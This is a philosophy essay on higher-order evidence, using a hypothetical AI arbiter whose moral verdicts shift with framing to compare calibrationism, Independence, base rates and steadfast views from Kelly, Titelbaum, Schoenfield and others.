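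Hermann's objection is more basic. She thinks it is odd to treat one's own moral beliefs like untasted glasses of wine. In her example, someone who believes it is wrong for a state to build a wall to keep refugees out could not sensibly claim to know nothing about that belief except that it is a moral one, because people's moral beliefs are closely connected to their feelings and actions. She also points out that there are no statistics on how often moral beliefs in general are true.

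The second complaint is correct, and it is the problem of the unknown r again. The first has less force against the arbiter. Hermann accepts that assigning probabilities to one's moral judgments can make sense in special circumstances, such as an experiment by Wheatley and Haidt. They hypnotised people to feel a flash of disgust on reading either "take" or "often", and those people judged wrongdoing more harshly when its description contained their word. A participant who saw the results could reasonably wonder how likely their own judgments were to be correct. The arbiter's situation is similar, except that the disturbance happens in its ordinary work. Hermann might object that such a condition can't be ordinary, because she thinks doubts need a background of judgments that nobody has reason to doubt. But the arbiter has such a background, since four-fifths of its verdicts are stable, even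 though it can't tell which.

She makes a stronger claim than Shafer-Landau about torturing a child for pleasure. Drawing on Wittgenstein, she argues that morally competent people can't be mistaken about whether it is wrong, since someone who doubted it would have to doubt their ability to make any moral judgment. Even if she is right, few of the arbiter's verdicts are likely to be this secure from error. Competent people disagree, for example, about whether a nurse may lie to a patient.

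The best evidence that verdict 17 belongs in a safer class would be a record of that very verdict. Thomas (2008), in *The Non-moral Basis of Cognitive Biases of Moral Intuitions*, explains Sinnott-Armstrong's rule with an example about cars. Even if Fords in general often fail to start, a driver can trust hers if she has started it many times without trouble. The arbiter has judged the nurse's case only once, so it has no such record.

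It could look at the type of case instead. Demaree-Cotton cites studies suggesting that order affects judgments about the trolley case with the lever but not the footbridge case, and only when the preceding case is similar. One explanation is that order matters only for cases with an ambiguous causal structure. Outside ethics, framing effects are weaker for extreme examples, such as a product in very bad condition, than for middling ones. This evidence is limited, since much of it comes from comparing group totals. It also gives little reason to trust verdict 17 more, because the nurse's lie, though more ordinary than a runaway trolley, isn't an extreme wrong.

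Another suggestion is that intuitions about which features of a case matter morally are more resistant to framing than verdicts about whole acts. As Andow (2017) points out in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, this would help a certain kind of intuitionist. It would help the arbiter less, because the arbiter may consistently think that deception counts against an act and that sparing someone distress counts in favor, and still change its mind about which outweighs the other.

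Classification can also help only to a limited extent, whatever features the arbiter uses. If 40 of its 100 verdicts are of a type with a flip rate of only 5%, the other 60 must have a rate of 30%, because the overall rate is 20%. With r at 0.95, expected accuracy rises to about 0.93 for the first group and falls to about 0.82 for the rest. An agent that finds a reason to put every one of its verdicts in a safer-than-average class has therefore made a mistake.

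Each verdict belongs to many classes. If verdicts about lying were unusually stable and verdicts about medicine unusually unstable, the arbiter could not determine from Sinnott-Armstrong's rule which rate to use for a lie told by a nurse. The rate for lies told by nurses would be more relevant than either, but narrower classes contain fewer cases from which to estimate a rate. The narrowest class contains only verdict 17. Its accuracy is either 0 or 1, and the arbiter can't find out which without knowing whether the verdict is correct.

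### Unreliable and anti-reliable judgment

If its error rate were high enough, should the arbiter reverse its verdicts? In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish an unreliable faculty, which doesn't track the truth well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to be wrong, and argue that the two call for extremely different responses. The arbiter would learn nothing from yes-or-no verdicts that were right half the time, but it would learn a lot from verdicts that were right 30% of the time, because the opposite verdicts would be right 70% of the time.

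Evidence that framing affects an agent's verdicts is evidence that the agent is unreliable. If wordings are as likely to lead towards the truth as away from it, even an agent whose verdicts are all determined by framing is right half the time. The formula gives a result below one half only if r is below one half, meaning that the agent gets most of its stable verdicts wrong, and framing effects are no evidence of that. So the arbiter has a reason to be less sure that the nurse acted wrongly, but not to conclude that the nurse did nothing wrong.

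Egan and Elga also prove bounds on how mistaken someone can reasonably think they are about a subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-doubt gives a simple argument of this kind. Suppose a woman has a credence above 0.99 in some claim and knows that she does. For her, the probability that she is confidently wrong is just the probability that the claim is false, which she puts below 0.01. So she can't coherently think there is also a 5% chance that she is confidently wrong. By the same reasoning, an agent that always sides with the answer it currently thinks more likely can't think any of its verdicts is more than 50% likely to be wrong, or expect to be wrong in more than half of them.

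It can think this about others, or about its own past, without the same problem. *Epistemic Self-Respect* (Christensen 2007) recounts Egan and Elga's example of a geologist, Professor X, who checks Professor Z's record and finds that Z's beliefs about geology are highly inaccurate. She then discovers that she is Professor Z. Egan and Elga say she should change her opinions about geology so that the description no longer fits her.

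The Stanford entry objects that this leaves her without a reason to change. If she thinks only her past self was unreliable, she has no reason to doubt her present opinions, and if she thinks her present self is unreliable, she is incoherent. The entry raises the same objection to a milder example, in which a man with a failing memory becomes less sure that a student's name is Sarah. His credence drops from 0.99 to 0.90, so hearing somebody call her Kate then affects it more. (If he is ten times as likely to hear this when her name isn't Sarah, his credence falls from 0.90 to about 0.47, whereas it would have fallen from 0.99 to only about 0.91.) According to the entry, Egan and Elga have shown how he should treat new evidence once his credence has dropped, but not why it should drop.

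The arbiter can avoid this dilemma by separating the verdict from its confidence in the verdict. It can believe that the process that produced verdict 17 gives the right verdict 86% of the time. Adjusting its confidence doesn't change how reliable that process is. If the arbiter lowers its credence in the verdict to 0.86, its belief about the process is consistent with the new credence and still explains why it made the change.

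The bounds also depend on how well agents know their own credences. Christensen imagines psychologists telling him that, like most people in his culture, he probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. If they are right, he should still put the probability at less than one in a million, so he should regard his present credence as far too high. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, also argues that real people can sometimes become more rational by regarding themselves as anti-experts, people whose beliefs on a subject tend to be wrong. Neither point matters much for the arbiter, which has a list of its verdicts and has evidence that it is unreliable but not that it is an anti-expert.

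### Doubting only the suspect verdicts

The arbiter might try to doubt only the verdicts it reached in circumstances known to distort judgment, instead of lowering its confidence in all 100. *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge* (Hutton 2025) develops a similar proposal for moral beliefs based on emotions. Indignation is an unreliable guide to wrongdoing, partly because people who are hungover or having a bad day get indignant about harmless remarks. But someone who notices the signs that an emotion doesn't fit its object, and then holds back from forming a belief, can form beliefs reliably even if their emotions are unreliable.

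This could work very well if the arbiter had a warning sign that accompanied, say, 80% of its frame-determined verdicts and only 10% of its stable ones. It would then set aside 24 of its 100 verdicts, 16 of them frame-determined. Only 4 of the 76 it kept would be frame-determined. With r at 0.95, the expected accuracy would be about 0.93 for the verdicts it kept and 0.65 for those it set aside. But if the sign accompanied both kinds of verdict equally often, the expected accuracy of the kept verdicts would still be 0.86.

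If someone had told Wheatley and Haidt's participants their trigger word, they could have looked for it in each description and used it as a sign like this. A person with a hangover usually knows they have one. But every case the arbiter judges comes in some wording and at some point in some order, so it can't identify the suspect verdicts by checking for a frame. It needs to know which frames changed its answer. Loaded words such as "lied" may be a clue, but most agents in the example above would have reached the same verdict without that word.

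Introspection is unlikely to provide the missing sign. In a passage that *Framing Effects* quotes, the philosopher Regina Rini argues that people can't isolate the irrelevant influences on their moral judgments by introspection, and that they may wrongly believe they have. This fits Schwitzgebel and Cushman's finding that reflection didn't shrink the effects among philosophers.

Thomas argues that many framing effects work by changing what people take the non-moral facts to be, for instance by making one consequence more noticeable than another. If so, people could remove much of the distortion by getting the facts straight, without checking their moral intuitions directly. The study he ran with Eddy Nahmias gives this some initial support. The arbiter could recheck the nurse's case to see whether it had overlooked what the patient stood to lose. But Thomas also says that people may be unaware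 of these shifts in what they notice, so the arbiter may not know what to look for. Until it finds a sign that distinguishes the verdicts determined by framing from the rest, it has no basis for doubting verdict 17 less than the others.

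## Calibrationism: match confidence to expected reliability

According to calibrationism, the arbiter's credence that the nurse acted wrongly should now be 0.86, its expected accuracy. If it was 0.99 sure when it gave the verdict, its odds fall from 99:1 to about 6:1. Aisha, at 0.5, now has no opinion about her fuel, whereas the arbiter still thinks the nurse acted wrongly, though less confidently.

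The view grew out of the debate about disagreement. According to Elga's equal weight view, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who learns that an adviser disagrees with them should assign the same probability to being right as they would have assigned, before thinking the issue through, to being right in a disagreement of that kind. They may take into account circumstances such as how much coffee each person has had or how absurd the other answer seems. Suppose a second agent is as reliable as the arbiter, makes its mistakes independently, and says that the nurse did nothing wrong. Beforehand, the arbiter would have thought them equally likely to be right in such a dispute, so its credence should fall to 0.5. If the second agent had agreed, the arbiter's credence should have risen to about 0.97.

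Roger White generalized Elga's view into the Calibration Rule, which he does not endorse. Under this rule, when someone draws a conclusion from any evidence, their credence in it should equal their prior expected reliability on that question. The rule applies even when nobody disagrees with them.

Calibrationism also requires confidence to match expected reliability exactly. On Thomas Kelly's rival view, the first-order evidence always keeps some weight, so Kelly might tell Aisha to become less confident but not to drop all the way to 0.5. For this reason, Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, does not count Kelly's view as calibrationist.

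### Why the original reasoning can't vouch for itself

Schoenfield divides calibrationism into two principles. The first says that credence should equal expected reliability. By itself, this doesn't rule out the confidence of a cocky pilot who argues, as the drugged puzzle-solver did, that his answer is correct and so this must be one of the times he got it right. He now expects to be highly reliable on this occasion, so his high credence satisfies the principle.

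The second principle, Independence, rules out the pilot's reasoning. That reasoning clears every verdict, so it can't help an arbiter find out which ones are sound. An arbiter that condemned the nurse only because of the word "lied" could use it to clear verdict 17, and so could one that excused the nurse.

Independence is easier to motivate than to state. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen argues that people should set aside the way their evidence bears on the question, not the evidence itself. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill and get different answers. One knows that the other is bad at sums with sevens, and the bill contains three. The figures on the bill support one answer or the other, but they are also evidence about who made a mistake, and it would be silly to ignore that. Similarly, the arbiter may take into account that its description contained the word "lied"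 if it knows that this word makes agents more likely to condemn. This is a fact about how the arbiter reached its verdict, and the arbiter can use it without assuming that the verdict is right.

Christensen's main example is Alicia, who works out from two reliable statements about people's birthdays that a third must be true, and is 0.99 confident in it. Then she learns that someone gave her a drug that makes people wrong about 30% of the conclusions they confidently reach in this way. Christensen thinks her credence should fall to about 0.7, even though her premises entail the conclusion and she made no mistake. On his view, she should set aside whether the premises support the conclusion and ask how likely it is to be true given that she confidently reached it while drugged.

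Kelly is among those who object that Independence makes people ignore evidence. Ye presents the difficulty as a clash between two attractive principles: a belief is rational if and only if the person's total evidence supports it, and it is irrational to hold a belief while believing that the process behind it is unreliable. The drug doesn't stop Alicia's premises from entailing her conclusion, so she seems unable to satisfy both. The arbiter's case is milder, because a process that is right 86% of the time is hardly unreliable, but the same conflict arises over how confident the arbiter should be.

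Christensen's account greatly weakens this objection. Alicia's evidence still matters, because without it she would never have reached a confident conclusion, and her credence of 0.7 depends on her having reached one. If the drug were weaker, her credence would stay closer to 0.99. Christensen also imagines a doctor whose blood test rules out one disease by a simple inference and another by complicated statistics. If she has taken a drug that impairs only statistical reasoning, she can remain confident that the patient doesn't have the first disease. In the arbiter's case, the facts about the nurse count because they led to the verdict, but the arbiter can't appeal to them a second time to show that the verdict was one of the good ones.

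A drawback is that, without an independent sign of which cases are clear, the arbiter has to assign the same 0.86 confidence to a blatant wrong and a close call.

### Being reliable and being rational

White's rule doesn't mention what the evidence supports or what it would be rational to believe. Other principles do. The best known is Rational Reflection, which tells people to defer to rationality as they would to an expert:

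Cr(A | Pr(A) = n) = n.

Here Cr stands for the person's own credences and Pr for the credences that are rational for them. On the supposition that the rational credence in A is n, their own credence in A should be n. If the arbiter thinks there is an even chance that the moral reasons warrant a credence of 0.9 in the nurse's guilt and an even chance that they warrant 0.3, its credence should be 0.6.

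Rational Reflection fails in an example from Timothy Williamson, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, even though the principle sounds hard to deny. Chloe looks at a clock with no markings, whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. Suppose the hand is at 20 and, given her eyesight, she should have a credence of 0.6 in 20 and of 0.2 each in 19 and 21. She can work out from the set-up that if the hand were at 19 or 21, her rational credence in 20 would be only 0.2. So if she learned that 0.6 was the rational credence in 20, she could infer that the hand was at 20 and become certain of it. But Rational Reflection requires her credence to stay at 0.6.

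Some philosophers reject the example because they think people can't rationally be unsure what their evidence is or what it supports. Elga instead amended the principle, so that people defer to what a rational person in their position would believe if certain of being rational. Dorst (2018) argues in *Higher-Order Uncertainty* that the original principle is inconsistent with any rational uncertainty about which credences one should have. If so, the principle would be a poor guide for someone who has just begun to doubt their own reasoning.

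Rules about reliability avoid the problem, because they depend only on how often Chloe reads the clock correctly. They also suit the arbiter better. Framing experiments give some information about how often verdicts are right, but much less about how strongly the moral reasons in a case support a verdict, which the arbiter would need to know to apply Rational Reflection. However, a rule about reliability doesn't settle whether it can be rational to hold a belief that one thinks one's evidence doesn't support.

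### The careful verdict and the botched one

Suppose two arbiters read about the nurse. One weighs the reasons correctly and concludes that the nurse acted wrongly, while the other misjudges the same reasons and concludes the opposite. Both then learn about framing, and under White's rule each should have a credence of 0.86 in its own verdict. Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, describes two objections Kelly made to such rules. The first is that the rules require equally large revisions from both arbiters, though only one made a mistake. The second is that they seem to make the second arbiter's belief rational as soon as it adjusts its confidence, despite its mistake.

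Schoenfield supports the second complaint with an example of the gambler's fallacy. Someone sees a coin land heads 100 times and concludes that the next flip will be tails. She has an excellent record of simple reasoning about coins in similar conditions, so her expected reliability is high and her confidence in tails is rational under the rule. A calibrationist might reply that she has no good reason to trust herself on this occasion, because her evidence doesn't support her conclusion. But by the same reasoning, Aisha would have no good reason to distrust herself, because her evidence does support her conclusion, and calibrationists hold that she does have such a reason.

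Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz defend a different rule, evidential calibration. It sets the agent's credence in the answer that the first-order evidence best supports equal to the agent's expected reliability, whatever the agent concluded. The second arbiter, which reached the opposite verdict, should then have a credence of 0.86 that the nurse acted wrongly. This rule answers both of Kelly's complaints, but it is hard to see how the second arbiter could follow it. As Bradley points out, the arbiter would seem to need to be able to tell which answer the evidence supports, and if it could, it should simply believe that answer and disregard its expected reliability. He compares this with the difference between telling someone to try their best to multiply 5 and 6 and telling them to multiply them correctly.

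Christensen's simpler reply to Kelly is that both arbiters responded properly to the news about framing, but the one that got every step right is more rational overall than the one that got the first one wrong. On this view, calibrating is necessary for a rational credence but doesn't make up for earlier mistakes. Schoenfield objects that this leaves the arbiter that erred with no rational credence to adopt. If it calibrates to its verdict, its credence rests on a mistake, and if it doesn't, it breaks the calibration rule.

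That objection is serious for anyone who wants a rule that always leaves a fully rational option open. It matters less for the arbiter, which has to decide how sure to be now, without knowing which of the two arbiters it resembles. But it does mean that calibrationism can't be a complete theory of rational moral belief. The rule covers how far the arbiter should trust its weighing of honesty against a patient's distress, but not how it should weigh them.

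### When wrongdoing is rare

In *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, Isaacs (2021) argues that the view relies on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of interpreting a test for something without considering how common that thing is. Suppose only one in 100 acts of a certain type is wrong, and the arbiter judges both wrong and innocent acts correctly 86% of the time. Out of 10,000 such acts, it condemns 86 of the 100 wrong ones and 1,386 of the 9,900 innocent ones. So only 86 of its 1,472 condemnations are correct, or about 6%. Its overall accuracy is still 86%, because almost all of its acquittals are correct.

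Schoenfield's 2025 paper, *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, gives the general formula for a yes-or-no instrument that is equally reliable in both directions. If the prior probability of a claim is p and the instrument's reliability is r, the probability of the claim after a positive reading is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

When p is 0.5, the formula gives r, so the simple rule is correct when both answers start out equally likely, as they did in the pilot case. When r is 0.5, the formula gives p. Someone who was 0.8 sure of a claim before using an instrument should therefore return to 0.8, not 0.5, on learning that the instrument is useless.

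Calibrationists can accept all of this by including base rates in expected reliability. The arbiter should then ask how often its condemnations of this kind of act are right, instead of how often its verdicts in general are right. Christensen's question about Alicia already has this form: how likely is her conclusion to be true, given that she reached it? So the base-rate objection refutes the simple rule but doesn't seem to refute the idea behind it.

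It does make the figure of 0.86 provisional. If seven in ten lies like the nurse's are wrong, the arbiter's credence should be about 0.93, and if only three in ten are, it should be about 0.72. A doctor can look up how common a disease is, but a base rate for wrongful lies has to come from somebody's moral judgments. The arbiter could make a rough estimate from its own judgments. If it condemned 60 of the 100 acts it judged, and it is right about 86% of both wrongful and permissible acts, then about 64 of them were wrong. Its condemnations should then get a credence of about 0.92 and its acquittals about 0.78. Without figures like these, 0.86 is right only if the arbiter would have thought both answers about the nurse equally likely before it considered the case.

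### Evidence that misleads ideal reasoners

Horowitz and Schoenfield point out that higher-order evidence predictably misleads ideal reasoners. An ideal reasoner already believes what its first-order evidence supports. If it responds to evidence of its own unreliability, it can only move away from those beliefs, so it can expect to become less accurate. Ordinary evidence sometimes misleads people, but they can't predict that it will.

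The arbiter's 100 verdicts illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of calibrating. As before, suppose 80 of them are stable and right 95% of the time, and the other 20 are frame-determined and right half the time. We score each verdict by the squared distance between the arbiter's credence and the truth, so lower scores are better. The table compares a credence of 0.95 in every verdict, which would suit an agent immune to framing, with a credence of 0.86.

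| Verdicts | Total score at 0.95 | Total score at 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 stable | 3.80 | 4.45 |
| 20 frame-determined | 9.05 | 7.59 |
| All 100 | 12.85 | 12.04 |

Calibrating makes the arbiter less accurate about its stable verdicts but more accurate overall. It would make an agent with only stable verdicts less accurate overall, but that agent, unlike the arbiter, would have received false information about its own reliability.

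One might object that principles of rationality should describe ideal reasoners, who do better by ignoring evidence of their own unreliability. Christensen replies that even a flawless agent can get misleading evidence that it is flawed, and would be irrational to dismiss it. This seems right if the agent can't tell that it is flawless. But it implies that rationality sometimes requires a response that a flawless agent could expect to reduce its accuracy, which many epistemologists find hard to accept. Schoenfield has tried to soften the conflict by distinguishing the best plan to carry out from the best plan to make, a proposal that belongs with the two-standard views.

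### The conflict with Bayesian updating

Bayesians hold that people should update by conditionalization. When they learn something, they should adopt the credences they previously had on the supposition that it was true. *Higher-Order Evidence and the Dynamics of Self-Location* (Topey 2022) explains why calibrating seems to break this rule. At home on Sunday evening, Aisha is disposed to be very confident that she will have enough fuel if the dials give certain readings. Supposing that she will also be short of oxygen on Monday makes no difference, because she can think clearly then and her condition in the air won't change how much fuel she has. On Monday she gets those readings along with the warning. According to conditionalization, she should be very confident that she has enough fuel, but according to calibrationism, she shouldn't be.

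Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that conditionalizing gives the highest expected accuracy of any way of updating. So on Sunday evening, Aisha should expect calibrating to make her less accurate than conditionalizing would.

Calibrationists could say that conditionalization has an exception for higher-order evidence. Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, argue that this exception would cover nearly everything. In their example, there are wood shavings on Roger's office floor, and it isn't clear how strongly they support the claim that he carves wood there. Learning that they support it strongly would make the claim more probable. If one thing makes another more probable, the second also makes the first more probable. So learning that Roger does carve wood in his office makes it more probable that the shavings were strong evidence, which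 means this discovery is partly evidence about evidence. The same reasoning applies to almost any discovery, as long as people are usually a little unsure what their evidence supports, and claims are more likely to be true when the evidence supports them. Hedden and Dorst allow that a narrower definition of higher-order evidence might avoid the problem, but they leave it to defenders of the exception to provide one.

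Christensen reaches a similar conclusion about reliability by imagining Alicia's drug weakened until it causes mistakes in 0.01% of cases instead of 30%. He finds no point at which calibration stops being relevant. Coffee might raise her expected reliability. If he is right, calibrationism applies in ordinary cases as well as emergencies. The evidence about framing changed an expected reliability that the arbiter already had.

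Since the exception would be so broad, it would be better to show there is no conflict. Topey develops Christensen's suggestion that the passage of time explains the difference between Sunday and Monday. Standard conditionalization doesn't handle self-locating beliefs well, which are beliefs about who, where or when one is. Someone who is certain it is noon should lose that certainty as the afternoon goes on, but conditionalizing never lowers a credence of 1. On Sunday, Aisha knows that her shortage of oxygen lies in the future, so it gives her no reason to doubt her present thinking. On Monday, she knows that it is Monday, so the same fact gives her a reason to doubt what she is thinking then.

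Schoenfield had argued that this doesn't help. Suppose Aisha learns on Monday, "I am short of oxygen now". According to Schoenfield, she would still maximise expected accuracy by updating on the fact that she gets this evidence on Monday, and that fact, judged from Sunday, doesn't count against her calculation. Topey replies that the self-locating element belongs in Aisha's background knowledge of what time it is, not in the warning, where Schoenfield puts it. Her Monday credences should match her Sunday credences, supposing that she had this evidence and that the intervening hours had passed. On that supposition, she can already on Sunday be unsure about the fuel. Topey also argues that the usual definition of expected accuracy needs revising for self-locating beliefs, and that under the revised definition calibrating maximises expected accuracy and standing firm does not.

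The arbiter has no counterpart to Sunday evening, because it is susceptible to framing whenever it thinks about morality. News about agents of its kind therefore gives it a reason to doubt its present judgment even when it only supposes the news to be true. So its credence in the nurse's guilt, conditional on the news and on its having reached this verdict, could have been 0.86 all along. Learning that both conditions hold would then leave it with the credence that conditionalization requires. A strict Bayesian could still object that an ideally rational agent would have known from the start exactly how the facts of the case bear on the verdict, and would have no use for evidence about its own reasoning.

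*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* takes up this objection. Schoenfield first tries treating the pilot's judgment that her readings support "enough fuel" as the output of an instrument. For the warning to send her back to 0.5, she must have started out undecided about which answer the readings support. But then, on the usual principles connecting the two levels, her credence in having enough fuel given the readings should also have been 0.5. So the readings by themselves support neither answer, and if she realises this, she can't then judge that they support one. The attempt fails because it uses rationality both as what the instrument detects and as the standard for using the instrument.

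Schoenfield's tentative solution is to deny that the pilot is unsure what rationality requires. She distinguishes the opinions someone would give at once from those they would reach on careful reflection. Before doing the sum, the pilot has no immediate opinion about what the readings show, but she trusts whatever opinion she would reach on reflection. When she learns that she is short of oxygen, she stops deferring to that reflective opinion and returns to 0.5. So she is uncertain only about the fuel and about how well her own mind is working.

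This departs from Bayesian updating, because the opinions that the pilot would reach on reflection don't change by conditionalization. The lack of oxygen puts some of them out of her reach. Schoenfield offers the model only as a sketch of what people do when they abandon such beliefs, not as a theory of ideal rationality. But it describes the arbiter well. The arbiter can treat its considered verdict as the reading of an instrument that is right 86% of the time, without needing a view about what a perfectly rational agent would conclude about the nurse's case.

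## The steadfast view: keep a well-founded verdict

Defenders of the steadfast view think it matters a great deal whether the arbiter weighed the reasons in the nurse's case well or badly. Treating verdict 17 as an instrument reading ignores this. Suppose the nurse's reasons for lying really were too weak, and the arbiter condemned the nurse because it saw this. Then it had good grounds for its confidence before it heard about framing, and it still has them, because the news changed nothing about the nurse, the patient or the lie.

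### What the moral reasons still support

In 2005, Thomas Kelly argued for something close to this view in cases where two equally capable people draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. His later paper *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* describes that earlier position. He accepted that a reasonable person's opinion is evidence about what the shared evidence supports, but doubted that it should change the mind of someone who already had all the evidence behind that opinion, mainly because this would count the same evidence twice. How much each person should revise their opinion would then depend on whose opinion fitted the evidence better, and someone who had judged it correctly might not have to revise theirs at all.

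Only part of this applies to framing. Like a colleague's opinion, the flip rate is evidence about how well the arbiter weighed the reasons, not direct evidence about the nurse. But the flip rate doesn't come from the facts of the nurse's case, so the arbiter can take it into account without counting those facts twice.

Kelly later changed his mind. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and correctly recognises the proof as sound. She shows it to her colleagues one at a time, and each independently says it fails. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain. He adds that even the first colleague's doubts should have moved her a little, since otherwise she could have ignored each colleague in turn.

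His other examples involve no disagreement. Someone who chooses between two job offers while drunk should be less sure of the choice than if sober, even if the reasoning was flawless, and the same goes for a calculation done late at night. Kelly argues more generally that people should be less confident when they learn that they are more likely than usual to have made a mistake. The arbiter has learned that its usual error rate is higher than it thought. This seems to be just as good a reason for caution, even though the arbiter is no more error-prone than usual.

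On Kelly's later view, the Total Evidence View, both kinds of evidence count, and no general formula determines how much. A proof is such strong evidence that one colleague's doubts shouldn't outweigh it. If a friend calculates that each person's share of a restaurant bill is $450, but the whole bill is less than that, the total alone is enough to dismiss the answer. But when a great many people judge independently, their opinions can far outweigh the evidence they started from.

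This gives Kelly an advantage over calibrationists, who may have to treat a blatant wrong and a close call alike. On his view, the arbiter may be surer about the blatant wrong because the reasons against it are stronger. He also asks why a judgment should cancel the facts it was based on. We treat a forecaster's opinion as evidence of rain, and red litmus paper as evidence of acid, because each is a fairly reliable sign. Nobody would throw out all their other evidence because the paper had turned red. A calibrationist can reply that the forecaster's opinion already reflects the weather data, whereas the litmus paper doesn't reflect our other evidence. The calibrationist can add that the facts about the nurse have likewise had their effect by leading to verdict 17.

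Kelly's deeper argument is that someone who judges well normally has more reason to trust their own judgment than someone who judges badly does, even without an independent test of either. Recognising that the evidence supports a conclusion justifies a person in thinking that it does, and someone who misjudges the evidence lacks that justification, however sure they feel. Kelly says the same holds between a person's correct judgment and the mistake they might have made instead, which is the comparison that matters for framing.

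The arbiter plausibly reached most of its 76 stable and correct verdicts by recognising what the moral reasons supported. That is hard to claim for the 10 that are right but frame-determined, since different wording would have led it to the opposite answer. Kelly can therefore explain why the 76 are better founded than the other 24. But the arbiter still can't tell which verdicts are among the 76, and Kelly grants that good and bad reasoning can feel exactly alike.

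How well Kelly's later view protects verdict 17 also depends on the arbiter's first-order evidence. Kelly discusses two people who watch a close horse race and see different horses win. Each has only how the finish looked as evidence. When they compare notes, they have two appearances of equal weight, and both should suspend judgment. If the arbiter's only evidence is that the nurse's lie struck it as wrong, its position is similar, because there is a one-in-five chance that the lie would have struck it differently if the case had been worded differently. The news should then lower its confidence roughly as much as calibrationists say.

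If its evidence is instead the moral reasons themselves, such as the patient's claim to the truth, that evidence is the same under every wording, and verdict 17 is more like the conclusion of a proof. This interpretation serves a defender of the steadfast view better. But weighing honesty against a patient's distress rarely gives anyone support as strong as a proof provides.

### Can it be rational to be wrong about rationality?

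Michael Titelbaum defends a stricter view, on which someone who drew the right conclusion should keep it whatever they later learn about their own reasoning. Titelbaum, in *Rationality’s Fixed Point*, starts from a premise that many philosophers accept, which is that epistemic akrasia is irrational. More precisely, no situation rationally permits someone to hold a belief while also believing that their situation forbids it. He then argues by contradiction:

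1. Suppose that a situation rationally requires a certain belief, but also permits someone to think that the belief is forbidden.
2. Then someone in that situation could think the belief forbidden and still be fully rational.
3. If this person lacks the belief, they lack something that rationality requires, so they aren't fully rational.
4. If they have the belief, they are akratic, so again they aren't fully rational.
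5. So there can't be such a situation.

Titelbaum extends this to other mistakes about what rationality requires, including mistakes about situations other than one's own. His slogan is that mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality. He restricts the claim to requirements people can know a priori, without relying on experience. Someone may rationally be wrong about whether the gauge reads half full, but not about what it would be rational to conclude if it did.

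Titelbaum argues that no testimony, however persuasive, can make it rational to believe a falsehood about what rationality requires. In his example, a trusted authority says that it is irrational to believe anything on an authority's word. If rationality required people to believe authorities, they would have to believe this too, and they would then hold a belief that they thought irrational. The rule about authorities therefore needs an exception. An exception only for statements that contradict the rule itself isn't enough, because several rules together can produce the same problem indirectly. Titelbaum concludes that every such rule has a broader exception, which covers all falsehoods about what rationality requires.

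Titelbaum applies this to two equally good reasoners, Greg and Ben, who do the same sum, which only Greg gets right. If a thousand mathematicians told Greg that his figures entailed a different answer, and he believed them, he would have a false belief about what his evidence required, so he would be irrational. Titelbaum thinks one dissenter and a thousand experts lie on a continuum, so Greg shouldn't give way to Ben either. He admits it feels preposterous for Greg to hold out against a thousand experts, and says everything he argues about this case applies equally to hypoxia. He also thinks the argument refutes Kelly's later view.

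The argument is much weaker when the evidence concerns framing. Greg goes wrong because enough experts would persuade him of a falsehood, but no flip rate could lead the arbiter to believe one. Even if the wording determined all its verdicts, the arbiter would only have reason to give up its opinion about what the moral reasons support. It would have no reason to believe that they support acquitting the nurse. At a flip rate of one in five, the arbiter should still think it probably weighed those reasons correctly. It can lower its credence to 0.86 without believing anything false about what its original evidence required.

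To rule this out, Titelbaum would have to show that it is irrational even to be unsure what rationality requires. He mentions that possibility, but the five steps above don't establish it. Skipper's *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?* presents an argument that would establish it. The argument uses a proof by Elga and relies on Rational Reflection, the principle of deferring to the rational credences.

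Suppose the arbiter thinks a certain set of credences might be the rational one. On the supposition that it is, the arbiter should agree with that set about everything, including whether it is the rational one. But on that supposition, the arbiter is certain that it is, so the set must itself include that certainty. This holds for every set the arbiter thinks might be rational. If the arbiter is unsure which set is rational, its own credences can't match any of them.

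Whether this supports the steadfast view depends on whether Rational Reflection is true, which the example of Chloe and the unmarked clock gives reason to doubt. Declan Smithies, among others, rejects the example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that an ideally rational agent always knows what rationality requires and which of its requirements apply. On this view, in an important sense, nobody can have misleading evidence about what their evidence supports, and Aisha already departs from ideal rationality if she doubts that her readings support "enough fuel".

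Smithies's claim applies unchanged to framing, because it isn't about disagreement. An ideal arbiter would know exactly how strongly the reasons count against the nurse, and a report about how often similar agents reverse their verdicts would give it no cause to doubt this. But the actual arbiter isn't ideal, and what an ideal agent would believe helps it only if it can work out what that belief is. Smithies has a separate account of agents who fall short of the ideal.

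Skipper accepts that an agent must be certain what it should believe, but denies that this makes it insensitive to evidence about its own reliability. The requirement concerns what the agent should believe given everything it now knows. If the arbiter knows the news about framing, it could in principle be certain that it should now have a credence of 0.86.

### Defences that apply especially to morality

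Some philosophers accept that people should often give way in disputes about sums or horse races, but not when moral convictions are at stake. Kieran Setiya asks us to imagine a stranger who is intelligent and well informed but has monstrous values. If we had to set aside our moral beliefs before judging which of us was more reliable, as Independence seems to require, we might find nothing to choose between us. We would then have to become much less sure that the stranger's values are wrong. Setiya finds this absurd, because the reasons that show the stranger's values to be monstrous also show that the stranger is a bad judge. (Katia Vavova replies that we should revise our beliefs only if we have good independent reason to think we are mistaken.)

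In the arbiter's case, the judge who might have reached the opposite verdict is the arbiter itself, with the same values and information but reading a different description, so there is no stranger to discredit. Excusing the nurse would not have been monstrous, either. Setiya's example shows at most that some opposing verdicts are so bad that we may reject them on moral grounds alone, and few of the verdicts that change with the wording are likely to be that bad.

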